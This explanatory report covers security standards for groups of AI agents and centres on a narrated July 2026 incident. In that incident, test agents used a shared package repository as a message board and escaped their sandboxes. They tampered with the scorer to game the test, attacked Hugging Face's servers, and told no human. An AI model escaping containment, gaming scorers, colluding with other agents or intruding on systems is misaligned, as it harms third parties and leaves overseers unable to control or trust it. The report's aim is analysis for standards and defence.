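# Security standards for collectives of AI agents

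## AI agents, security subjects and what a standard does

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it plan, use tools and act over many steps. The model by itself only turns text into more text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes two layers of software around the model. The harness runs a loop in which the model plans a step, the harness turns the model's output into an action, such as a search or a payment, and the outcome goes back to the model as input for the next step. The harness can also pause the loop at a checkpoint until a human approves. The scaffold is the rest of the software, which gives the model its tools, memory and outside services. This definition of an agent requires the loop, so it excludes a chatbot that drafts a refund letter but includes a system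 that looks up the order, checks the policy, sends the money and writes to the customer.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government body that publishes widely used security guidance, gives a similar description in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). In that description, one "agent system" may contain several sub-agents, plus software that orchestrates them. The everyday word "agent" therefore sometimes covers a small group, and anyone counting agents first has to decide where one ends.

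An agent runs on a model, which is a large file of numbers that normally stays the same while in use. A provider can load that file onto many machines, and each machine can work on many separate tasks at once. An *instance* is one running copy of an agent, with its own task, memory and record. If a retailer starts a new instance for each customer query and receives four thousand queries in a day, it runs four thousand instances of one agent that day, some for only a few seconds. Coding products already do something similar within a single job, when a lead agent starts worker agents to handle sub-tasks in parallel.

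All those copies share a model and a set of instructions, but Reid and colleagues treat each one as a distinct entity because each has its own context, meaning the text and data it has taken in so far. One instance may have read a malicious web page that the other 3,999 never opened, and anyone investigating the resulting damage needs to know which one it was. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), which argues for giving AI systems identifiers, also uses the term *instance* and explains that telling instances apart helps with investigating a complaint and with allocating liability if an outsider hijacked one of them. The model's name is little help, since every copy shares it and an attacker can type the same name into a request.

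An instance usually has an *operator*, the organisation that runs the agent and can change or stop it, and a *principal*, the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acts. When a traveller uses a travel company's booking agent, the company is the operator and the traveller is the principal. The traveller authorised the booking but probably cannot turn the agent off. Within a single firm, the operator and the principal are often the same, which makes it easy to forget that the roles are different.

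### The subject in computer security

Computer security has long distinguished between subjects and objects. The *object* is the thing acted upon, such as a file, a customer record or a payment system. The *subject* is the active party, or "the entity requesting to perform an operation upon the object" in one of the definitions in NIST's glossary entry *subject*. An access rule sets what a subject may do to an object, for example read it but not change it. NATO guidance allows the subject to be an autonomous service or application, as well as the human people usually picture, so long as it acts on behalf of some person or organisation with the authority to perform the operation. An AI agent with a principal fits that description.

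Open-Measure's *Subject (Dictionary Entry)*, a reference page on identity management, warns that the literature uses the term inconsistently. Some writers mean a running program, while others mean the party on whose behalf it runs. The page favors the definition in a 2006 textbook by Benantar, in which a subject is a running process that takes on the identity and privileges of a single principal, and one principal may launch several processes. An employee with a dozen agents at work is in roughly the same position as that principal, with agent instances in place of processes. One older definition in NIST's entry makes the subject a *set* of active entities. This is a weak precedent for groups of AI agents, since those entities operate within roles on behalf of individual users, but it shows that a subject can consist of more than one entity.

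For access control alone, a subject matters only at the moment of the request. Accountability, which the National Academies' *Appendix F Glossary* defines as the concept that individual subjects can be held responsible for actions within a system, also requires a name that outlasts the request and a record tied to that name. In this wider sense, a *security subject* is anything that has an identity, a set of permissions, a log of its conduct, and duties that it or its owner must meet. The phrase itself is not new. The glossary entry *subject* from ATIS, a telecommunications standards body, traces it to a technical report by ECMA, another standards organisation. A security subject need not be a legal or moral person, and even an office printer can qualify.

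A standard's requirements have different consequences depending on which subject they apply to, even when the agent is the same. Suppose a firm has an agent that pays suppliers' invoices.

One option is for the agent to log in with the accountant's own *user account*. It may then do everything the accountant may do, including much that has nothing to do with invoices. The log records every payment under the accountant's name. If the agent misbehaves, the firm can lock the account, but this locks out the accountant too. *Back to the Future*, Fisher and Galluzzo's 2026 NIST article on identity for agents, objects to this arrangement because it lets the agent impersonate the user and undermines non-repudiation, the property that nobody can later plausibly deny having done something. *IDs for AI Systems* adds that user accounts help with monitoring by separating the activity of different users,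 but they don't separate the activity of several agents belonging to one user.

A *service account* belongs to software instead of a person, so the accountant's name no longer appears in the log and the firm can set permissions to suit the job. But firms tend to share such accounts among several programs. The permissions then have to be wide enough for all of them, and the log doesn't show which one acted. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), guidance from an industry group, describes a failure scenario almost identical to the example here. An invoice agent with broad write access reads malicious instructions hidden in its input (a prompt injection), alters supplier records and starts fraudulent payments, all under a shared technical account. *Machine Identity Management*, by the consultancy SPR, makes the vendor's but hardly controversial observation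 that it is hard to suspend one agent when other systems rely on the same account.

The security subject can also be the company. Its permissions are licences and contracts, outsiders monitor it through financial accounts and inspections, and a court or regulator can order it to stop. A regulator can also impose requirements that no account setting can, such as putting a person in charge of each agent. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a proposed governance scheme for machine identities, gives every AI identity a designated human owner who is genuinely accountable for it. However, treating the company as the subject does not separate one instance from another. Knowing that the company paid a fraudulent invoice does not show which instance paid it, and nobody would shut down a whole firm to stop one instance.

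The Coalition for Secure AI therefore wants requirements to apply at a lower level, to each running instance. Each instance should get its own identity, derived from its code, configuration and policy, so that permissions and audit belong to that instance. The same guidance also recommends an identity that lasts for an agent's whole life, across many tasks, and does not quite explain how the two recommendations fit together. The trade-off is that a short-lived identity ties an act to one copy, while a long-lived one lets people notice that the same agent has been going wrong for months. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public whether an agent's identity metadata should be fixed or change with the task. In practice a firm will probably need several subjects at once, with logs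 kept for each instance and the company held liable.

### What a security standard consists of

A security standard sets out requirements for a class of subjects in enough detail that someone can check whether a subject meets them. It has a scope, a set of controls, a description of what counts as evidence, and a procedure for judging that evidence.

Much of what a standard does depends on its scope. Booth and colleagues, for example, limit their planned project to agents inside enterprises, where an organisation can see and control what its agents access. They leave external agents from untrusted sources to a possible later phase. That is a sensible place to begin, but a firm could follow the resulting guide fully and learn nothing about outside agents that reach it through its website.

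A *control* is a single safeguard that a standard requires or recommends, such as a limit on failed log-in attempts or a rule that a second person approves large payments. Reid and colleagues distinguish controls that prevent a failure from those that detect one under way and limit the damage. They call the identity systems and logs on which both kinds depend "foundational controls", and they use the term "assurance activities" for checking whether controls work.

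That checking is called *conformity assessment*. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for this vocabulary, defines it as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", though an assessment can also demonstrate that they are not. The standard calls the entity to which the requirements apply the *object*. This is the same entity as the security subject in the wide sense. The terminology can be confusing because "subject" and "object" are opposites in access control. Examples in the standard include products, processes, persons and organisations, "or any combination thereof".

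For example, a standard might require every instance to have its own credential. The evidence might be a list of the instances that ran last month, a list of the credentials the firm issued, and the logs that connect them. A tester could start two instances and try to use one's credential from the other. An auditor would collect the records and judge objectively how far they meet the requirement. ISO/IEC notes that the requirements have to exist before the audit begins, so that the auditor can obtain the relevant information. This limits what an audit can find, because the auditor has no reason to collect records of how instances affect one another if no requirement covers it.

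ISO/IEC classifies assessments by who carries them out. A first-party assessment is done by the organisation that provides the object being assessed, or by the object itself. A second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest in the object, such as a customer. A third-party assessment is done by a body that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object. An assessment by an outside consultant still counts as first-party if the consultant works on the firm's behalf and under its control.

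Standards bodies adapt existing standards to new technologies because writing a new standard for each one would be slow. NIST keeps a large general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. Its companion, *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*, selects three starting sets of controls, called baselines, for systems where a security failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. An *overlay* fits the controls to one kind of system. According to NIST's *Security and Privacy Control Overlay Overview*, an overlay can add, modify or remove controls in a baseline, explain how a control applies to a given technology, and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open, such as the number of failed log-ins allowed. NIST is preparing overlays for AI, and its *COSAiS Use Cases* lists single agents and multi-agent systems as separate cases.

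A requirement in a security standard becomes binding when a statute, a regulator's order or a contract gives it force. The Coalition for Secure AI writes MUST in capitals throughout its guidance, as technical specifications usually do, but a company that ignores the guidance breaks no law by doing so. ISO and IEC standards are also voluntary. The same text can be binding for some organizations and optional for others. US federal agencies have to apply the NIST baselines that Ross and Pillitteri prepared for the federal government, while a private firm may use only the parts it wants, unless a customer has made the baselines a condition of sale. Binding rules can also be narrower than voluntary ones. Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires that people be told they are dealing with an AI system, but *IDs for AI Systems* observes that they may still not know which one.

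### From one agent to a group

In most of these arrangements, the subject is a single thing with one owner. But agents that work for different employees can already interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases, without anyone having planned a group. When Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of industry representatives for their 2026 report, they had yet to see an organisation deliberately connect different agents across several business functions.

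The Coalition for Secure AI lists a threat in which two or more agents pass data or relay calls to perform an action that none of them could perform alone. Each agent might hold a proper identity and stay within its permissions, so an inspector who checked them one at a time could approve them all. Reid and colleagues conclude that failures between agents "do not decompose across individual agents", and that governance must target the system of interacting agents. NIST was more tentative in January 2026, when it asked the public which threats affect multi-agent systems as distinct from single agents.

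The phrase "any combination thereof" in ISO/IEC's definition allows requirements to apply to a group, but it doesn't provide the evidence, such as logs, that an auditor would need to assess one. A *collective* is a set of agents that an assessor has to judge together because they coordinate. Applying a standard to a collective would require working out what identifies it, what it may do beyond its members' combined permissions, and who can stop it when its members answer to different operators or when nobody set out to create it.

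## July 2026: isolated agents that formed an attacking group

In July 2026 a group of AI agents, which had formed without anyone intending it, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had started the agents as separate runs of a test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. In its technical report, published in August, OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of an agent collective attacking without authorisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside account, came out the same day. For that investigation, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, independent organisations that study AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and transcripts.

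The test was ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack software. Each task gives an agent a program and a specific vulnerability in it, which the agent must use to retrieve a piece of data called the flag. OpenAI ran the tasks in sandboxes, which are virtual computers closed off from the internet and the rest of the company's network. But agents often need to install software packages, so the sandboxes could reach JFrog's Artifactory, a package repository that OpenAI hosted internally. Artifactory became a *shared channel*, a medium through which agents can affect one another, whether or not anyone meant it for messages.

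About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model. OpenAI had trained it partly for persistence and for collaboration between agents, and never intended to release it. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, but for the test OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests.

### Notes in a package repository

The message-passing started two months earlier, in training runs on tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive. It had no internet access, so the task was impossible, although OpenAI hadn't intended that. The agent tried to get out through Artifactory and failed, but left a file there. On 12 May another agent couldn't reach a protein database file it needed, so it saved a note in Artifactory for any agent that might have the file: "Agent seeks [filename];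 upload if found!"

From 13 May, other agents came across such notes and added their own. The credential OpenAI had given them for installing packages also let them write files, so they didn't have to break into anything. Many sandboxes shared that credential, so a log of its use would not be enough by itself to identify which agent had written what.

By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, helped by information from the notes. Around then, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory.

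The next day, 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert after detecting a scan of network ports inside the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and noted that the agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Another alert came on 5 July, after the agents' activity had overloaded Artifactory and brought it down. This time responders found an unauthorised account, unauthorised repositories and add-ons that could run commands. They took the server offline the same day, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and started a fresh copy. The rebuild wiped the message board as a side effect. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know that the board existed or understand what the messages between agents meant. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

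People at OpenAI had seen the message board at least twice before July, but nobody treated the agents as a group. OpenAI has only partly explained why, and in August it was still reviewing how its staff had responded. A mundane explanation fits the dates. Both alerts were about machines, and the staff who responded to them were not the ones who knew that agents were leaving each other notes. In June, the on-call staff could attribute a port sweep to a hacking test. In July, the responders found a crashed, compromised server and repaired it. OpenAI has since begun writing escalation rules that list unauthorised coordination between agents as a trigger, which suggests that responders had no such rule at the time.

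*OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), a commentary from the security research firm IANS, attributes the missed warnings to gaps in monitoring and governance. That seems fair, but the July responders were not slow. They fixed the immediate problem by wiping the notes, which left its cause in place. OpenAI had trained its internal model during the weeks when the board was up, and had unknowingly rewarded some agents for using improvised channels.

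### From one request for help to 1,200 agents

When the tests resumed, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, some with budgets large enough to run for days. One of them later called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. By the evening of 8 July, it had concluded that its task was impossible and had noticed traces of other agents in Artifactory, so it created a folder whose name was a request for ideas. Other agents saw the folder and replied with folder names of their own. One wrote in its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before acting, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Three hours after the request, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

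PHASEONE10841 did not know that a different set of agents had started a smaller board about five hours earlier, in another part of Artifactory. Agents had therefore come up with the idea of a board twice in one day, on a server that OpenAI had just rebuilt.

METR counts roughly 1,200 agents and over 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents, a small minority of those launched, later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The board tended to attract agents that were stuck and had time left. No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet OpenAI found that these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The more reasoning OpenAI allowed agents to do, the more likely they were to join.

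Within hours, these agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the task. OpenAI's version of the scorer would have accepted these flags because it did not check the agents' transcripts. But some of the agents had read the research paper behind ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. The agents then spent days trying to get past this check.

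The mistake strongly shaped the group because it gave agents with many different tasks the same problem of how to fool the scorer. A solution found by any one agent would work for all of them.

### How the agents organised themselves

On the morning of 9 July, a new agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger budget found the board. METR calls it PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI asked for part of the name to be removed. PHASEONE10841 sent the new agent a file of notes and handed over its research. PHASEONE[big] wrote in its chain of thought that it should build a way to delegate and "not own everything", and it began assigning work.

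PHASEONE[big] sent hundreds of assignments to named agents. Some went to agents trying to replace the target programs with easier ones, and others to agents trying to tamper with the scorer or the transcripts. Around 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contain small, successful tests of such tampering. Agents that took on this work often passed parts of it to others. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with PHASEONE[big].

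The group had no single commander. METR estimates that PHASEONE[big] sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and others in the group sent the rest. Its share started nearer 20% and fell to about 5% by 11 July as other coordinators became busier.

Because so many agents worked on the same servers and files, they developed rules for sharing them. An agent could be the "owner" of a file, post HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, or post VETO to block a plan. In one case the owner of a shared file went silent and the file disappeared. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore it, because the team had agreed that only the owner would write there. It looked up what the team had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and uploaded the copy when no one vetoed the plan. The owner later returned and thanked it.

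The rules often failed as well. One agent announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections, which was too short for anyone to answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reproduces a complaint that another agent was blocking a queue and had ignored requests to pause. On 13 July one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action nobody wanted. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically so others could check who had sent them. By the end of that day at least 19 agents had published keys and the board held 429 signed messages. But at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

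Some of the group's experiments required an agent to put its own task at risk. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't observe how the scorer works. But it could leave behind a script that would report to the board afterwards. The script might spoil the agent's score, and the agent would never see the result. PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters to find agents that had little budget left and persuade them to try. Another agent was reluctant to run a different risky experiment. It was told that it had nothing to lose because it had already spoiled its chances, and that the result would save "hundreds". A third still had a very large budget and was asked to end its run early. It wrote: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." In a separate test, an agent volunteered for a step that might crash its sandbox, announced the attempt and never posted again.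 Within minutes other agents were posting warnings on the board not to repeat it.

METR and some of the agents used the word "altruism", which may be a little generous here. Several of the volunteers believed their own scores were already lost, so they were giving up very little. The agent that first proposed the reporting scripts deleted its own script minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its score too high. But METR noticed no agents that took from the board while steering others towards their own tasks, and it found many that shared discoveries with no benefit to themselves. The group could run experiments that no single agent could have run. METR judges that even one agent of similar ability working for a very long time probably could not have got some of the results.

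### The attack

The agents became interested in Hugging Face because of the scorer problem. On 9 July PHASEONE10841 found a restricted dataset there with records of agents working on a similar test, and asked on the board whether anyone had credentials. On 10 July an agent found 14 leaked user credentials in a public dataset and posted them. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to get internal data from Hugging Face's servers. Another agent reproduced the method and shared it, and hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing. That afternoon an agent called JAN183411 ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. It became one of the coordinators, assigning other agents to separate "lanes" of the attack.

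METR looked at the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. Over 90% of them joined the attack, some perhaps only briefly. By that afternoon, about 60% of the messages and files on the board were about it.

The agents went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access across several of Hugging Face's clusters in under 13 hours. In total, they ran code on 41 production servers, took credentials and a limited amount of private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts belonging to users of other services. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets.

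Most of the attackers seem to have joined because the attack looked useful and was already under way, without needing an order. METR used an AI model to label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each. Of these, 97 hoped to learn about the scorer or gain access to it, 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. METR had no time to check the labels closely, but the gap between 97 and 25 is wide.

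Many agents wrote that their actions were out of bounds. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." A few held back. One recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. Another wanted to email the owner of a dataset from a hijacked account and asked on the board for consent, but dropped the idea when a peer vetoed it as social engineering. Peers could also push an agent to go ahead. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted GO and set a six-minute deadline.

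No agent told a human what was happening. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some of these agents wrote that reporting wasn't their task, and others wrote that they saw no way to do it.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and METR doesn't know why. All eleven agents that METR had identified as the attack's main coordinators were inactive by early that day. Activity fell sharply, and on 13 July Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. But agents with a new coordinator turned back to OpenAI's own systems and regained administrator rights over Artifactory the same day. On 19 July agents took control of a cluster in OpenAI's research environment. Some of them ran on a different internal model and had started in a separate test run. They got in with keys and code that earlier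 agents had left in Artifactory.

### Tracing and containment

Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported an attack by an autonomous agent system. The company had already reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, but did not know which model the agents ran on. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

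On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. Responders linked it to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs that day, but did not yet suspect a connection to Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with an intrusion into its own systems. Its investigators had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

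Tracing the attack thus depended on a call that OpenAI made for another reason. Hugging Face had a detailed record of what the attackers did, and at some point it also had OpenAI's server name, but a server name alone doesn't show whether its owner is the attacker or another victim. OpenAI had the agents but did not know whom they had attacked. It publicly disclosed the attack on 21 July, ten days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers.

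In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. They blocked ExploitGym from running, cut off outbound network access from the sandboxes, and later removed Artifactory from the research environment. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down every workload using the internal model's family, and they locked away the model files. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July, it shut down another version from the same family, which it had identified only after the first sweep. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused AI training for two weeks, and that outside experts estimated the computing cost of the investigation at $4 million to $15 million.

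OpenAI was about as well placed to stop these agents as any operator could be, because it owned the models and the sandboxes and could switch off the channel. The last shutdown still came ten days after the alert.

### What OpenAI and METR make of the causes

OpenAI describes the incident as "an outlier scenario" in which three unusual conditions coincided: the test contained impossible tasks, the models kept working at them for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew the models away from their goals. It adds that the agents ran without the safeguards used in its products, which include filters, standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions.

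There is strong evidence that some tasks were impossible, and METR agrees that these tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. Their exact number is less certain. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, but only 22% of tasks had not been solved by any model. The figures may differ because a model can sometimes get the right flag by another route.

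The word "outlier" fits the other conditions less well. The scale of the July attack was certainly unusual, but the behaviour that led to it had been around for two months. The first notes, in May, came from agents working on a spreadsheet and a protein file. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind its internal model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly flat, but that the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply. It thinks the behaviour began as a spillover from training in which agents were supposed to work together. Several OpenAI researchers told METR's team that these models had tended to set up improvised message boards since May, and METR notes that such boards have turned up in incidents with other companies' agents. METR's investigation did not cover whether the attack was part of a broader pattern.

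The accounts also differ on what the agents were after. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test. According to METR's analysis, about 60% of the 100 agents it examined mainly wanted to understand or reach the scorer, and roughly 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records, although the two motives are hard to separate. In its August account, OpenAI came somewhat closer to METR's view, acknowledging that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the correct flag. An agent that only wanted an answer would have had little reason to continue. These agents had taken on the board's project, and OpenAI now lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among the four patterns of misbehaviour behind the incident.

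OpenAI has some evidence that its usual safeguards would have made a difference. In preliminary tests after the incident, a model was over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when it ran with the software and instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. The automatic reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. But the hundredfold reduction is a rate for individual runs, and in July the attack spread after one agent found a way in and another posted a working copy. With tens of thousands of agents running at once, a few might still try, and the others would soon learn what those few had found from a board like this one.

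## When a set of agents counts as one collective

An assessor can judge several agents together as one collective if they coordinate, which requires two things. Their actions must depend on one another, so that without the others an agent would have acted differently, or the person directing it would have used it differently. Their actions must also contribute to a result that they bring about together. Common ownership is a poor criterion, because a company can run thousands of unrelated agents, and agents from different companies can form a collective.

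The definition applies to particular conduct over a particular period, so agents that attack a server together on Friday may have been unrelated on Monday. A collective can form without anyone planning it, and its members need not know how many they are. Two agents bidding against each other at an auction depend on each other, but they are not a collective because each is trying to make the other lose. A thousand copies of one agent that make the same mistake at the same time are not a collective either, because each copy would have made it alone.

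Several familiar terms overlap with *collective*. A *fleet* is a set of agents that one operator manages together, and its members may never affect one another. A *pipeline* passes work through fixed stages. Reid and colleagues describe customer-service systems in which a router agent hands a query to a specialist, often with only one agent active at a time. Such a system is the simplest kind of collective, with known members and influence running in one direction.

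*Multi-agent system* is a broader term. Reid and colleagues use it for any system with more than one agent in which the agents can affect what the others do or know. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) adds that agents can do this by changing a shared environment as well as by sending messages, and it includes agents with competing objectives. *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition, in which the agents "work together" across organisational boundaries. Under the broader definitions, a market of rival trading agents is a multi-agent system. If the agents react to one another's sales and the price collapses, the system has failed without a collective having caused the failure.

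Engineers use *swarm* to mean many units that follow local rules without a central controller. Writers also use the word loosely for any large group of agents, including the July 2026 group, in which coordinators handed out work. A *botnet* is a set of hijacked machines that carry out an attacker's commands. It counts as a collective when the attacker uses the machines together, but a collective doesn't need anyone in command.

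### Four tests

No investigator can rerun events with some of the agents missing, so the definition needs tests that work on the available evidence.

*Common control* is the easiest test to apply. Agents count as one collective if a single operator or principal can change or stop them all, which can be checked from ordinary business records such as deployment logs, credentials, contracts and bills. The test wrongly includes every fleet and misses any group whose members answer to different owners. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers, in which one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share a set of rules, or nobody governs the whole. The test can be relied on to find a group only in the single-organisation tier.

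A *common goal* is harder to establish. An agent's instructions show what someone told it to do, and its reasoning text may show what it is pursuing, but the two can differ. Thousands of agents trying to buy tickets to the same concert nominally have the same goal, but they are competing with each other. The test also misses agents that start with different tasks and later take up a joint project, as happened in July 2026.

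Goals also come in degrees. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, a framework for auditing collusion, describe an agent as if it were maximising

(1 − λ) × score on the assigned task + λ × score on the coalition's hidden goal

where λ runs from 0, for an agent that works only on its assigned task, to 1, for an agent that works only for the coalition. No agent calculates λ. It is the auditor's summary of how the agent behaves, and it can be above zero even when the instructions imply zero. An auditor who reads only the instructions would miss that.

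To apply the *communication* test, an investigator needs message logs, or a record of which agents wrote to and read from each shared file or service. Used alone, the test counts any two agents that have exchanged a price as one collective. It also misses messages hidden inside innocent-looking text (steganography), which Schroeder de Witt lists among the threats from interacting agents.

A search for messages between agents can miss ones in plain view. Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, analysed the public record of a small German wiki that thousands of agents used as a message board for about six weeks in mid-2026. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI models. The first search, for everyday words such as "message", "reply" and "contact", found 33 relevant edits. Murtuza then read samples, searched for the words the agents actually used, such as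 "relay", "cohort" and "R3" (the third round of a task), and found 4,320 relevant edits, or 31.6% of the 13,692 total.

The test of *coordination in behaviour* uses the agents' actions, not their messages, to check whether those actions fit together more closely than the agents' separate habits would predict. This requires a timed record of what each agent did and a baseline, which is an estimate of how the same agents would have behaved with no influence on one another. With a poor baseline, the test includes agents that merely run on the same model, follow the same instructions or react to the same news. The test tends to miss agents that coordinate only once, and agents that divide up the work, because their actions may look nothing alike.

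### The tests on five cases

| Case | Common control | Common goal | Communication | Coordination in behaviour | A collective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An orchestrator with sub-agents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strangers' agents in a marketplace | No | No, though their goals look alike | Yes | Can appear so, because they react to the same prices | No, unless some of them act jointly |
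| Identical instances that never communicate yet act alike | Usually | Yes, on paper | No | Appears so, unless the baseline allows for the shared model | No |
| Isolated instances that find a shared channel | Yes, if one operator runs them | Often not at first | Yes, if anyone logs the channel | Yes, once they act on what they find there | Yes, from that point |
| One person running many agents under separate accounts | Yes, but hidden | Usually | Possibly none | Yes, if the person times or divides their actions | Yes, if the person uses them as a set |

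Only the orchestrator fully passes all four tests, but a test is also least necessary for this group because its designer already knows its members.

In the marketplace, the communication test wrongly classifies nearly everyone as part of a collective, yet it can miss sellers that collude. Murtuza cites experiments in which simple pricing programs learned to collude without any explicit channel between them. These programs are a collective because each one's price depends on the others' prices, and together they keep prices high.

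Identical instances are harder to classify, because they can do as much harm as a collective without coordinating. If a thousand copies of a shopping agent all place an order at nine o'clock, the shop's website may go down. Cutting the copies off from one another would not prevent this, since nothing passed between them. Copies could in principle coordinate without contact, if each one predicted what the others would probably do and planned around it. They would then be a collective, but an investigator could hardly prove it unless their reasoning text mentioned the other copies.

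When one person runs fifty agents under fifty names to post reviews of a restaurant, the agents may never communicate with each other. The person coordinates them, and each review is worth posting only as one of the fifty. The common-control test correctly identifies the agents as one collective if the investigator can get the payment or login records. Anyone without those records sees fifty seemingly unrelated reviewers and can judge only by their behaviour.

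Control and goals are therefore weak evidence of whether agents influenced each other. They are more useful for choosing which agents to investigate and finding out who is responsible for them. The best evidence of a collective is a channel between the agents, signs that they used it, and actions that changed as a result.

### Measuring coordination between language-model agents

Developers often credit a group's success to effects "greater than the sum of its parts" without checking for them. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues for testing for such effects by separating what each agent's behaviour predicts alone from what only the combination predicts. Its main example for groups of agents is Riedl's experiment in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025).

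In an experiment by Riedl, ten agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each name a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see one another's guesses or know the size of the group. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten adjust their guesses in the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so the group does better when its members settle into different roles. Riedl ran 200 groups with plain instructions, 200 with an invented persona for each agent, and 200 with personas and an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

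One of Riedl's measures uses mutual information, written *I*, which is the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

*S* = *I*(group's error now; group's error next round) − the sum, over all ten agents, of *I*(that agent's guess now; group's error next round)

A positive *S* means that the group as a whole predicts its next error better than the sum of the agents' separate contributions. Overlap between agents lowers the score, so a group can coordinate and still have a negative score. Riedl compared the real scores with scores from shuffled data. One method was to shift the agents' guesses in time, so that each agent kept its own pattern but the patterns no longer lined up.

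When tested one at a time, about 3.5% of the 600 runs were significant at the 5% level, fewer than chance alone should produce. Combined, the runs gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶, which is good evidence that groups like these tend to have some joint structure. But an investigator usually has only one incident to work from, and the test is close to useless for deciding whether one particular group has that structure.

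Another measure was how well any three agents' guesses predict the group's next error. It was indistinguishable from zero with plain instructions and with personas alone, and clearly positive (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴) when the agents were told to think about the others. So a sentence in a prompt can change how closely a group coordinates. That sentence did not significantly change how often the groups succeeded, so success is a bad guide to coordination. Three other large models gave similar results, while a small one, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly failed to stop swinging back and forth. These results all come from a single guessing game, and most of the measures cover only pairs or threes of agents.

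As Riedl says, the agents in the game did not communicate directly. But the feedback in each round depended on all ten guesses, so each agent could affect the other nine. The feedback was a shared channel, so these groups are not examples of isolated copies that merely act alike.

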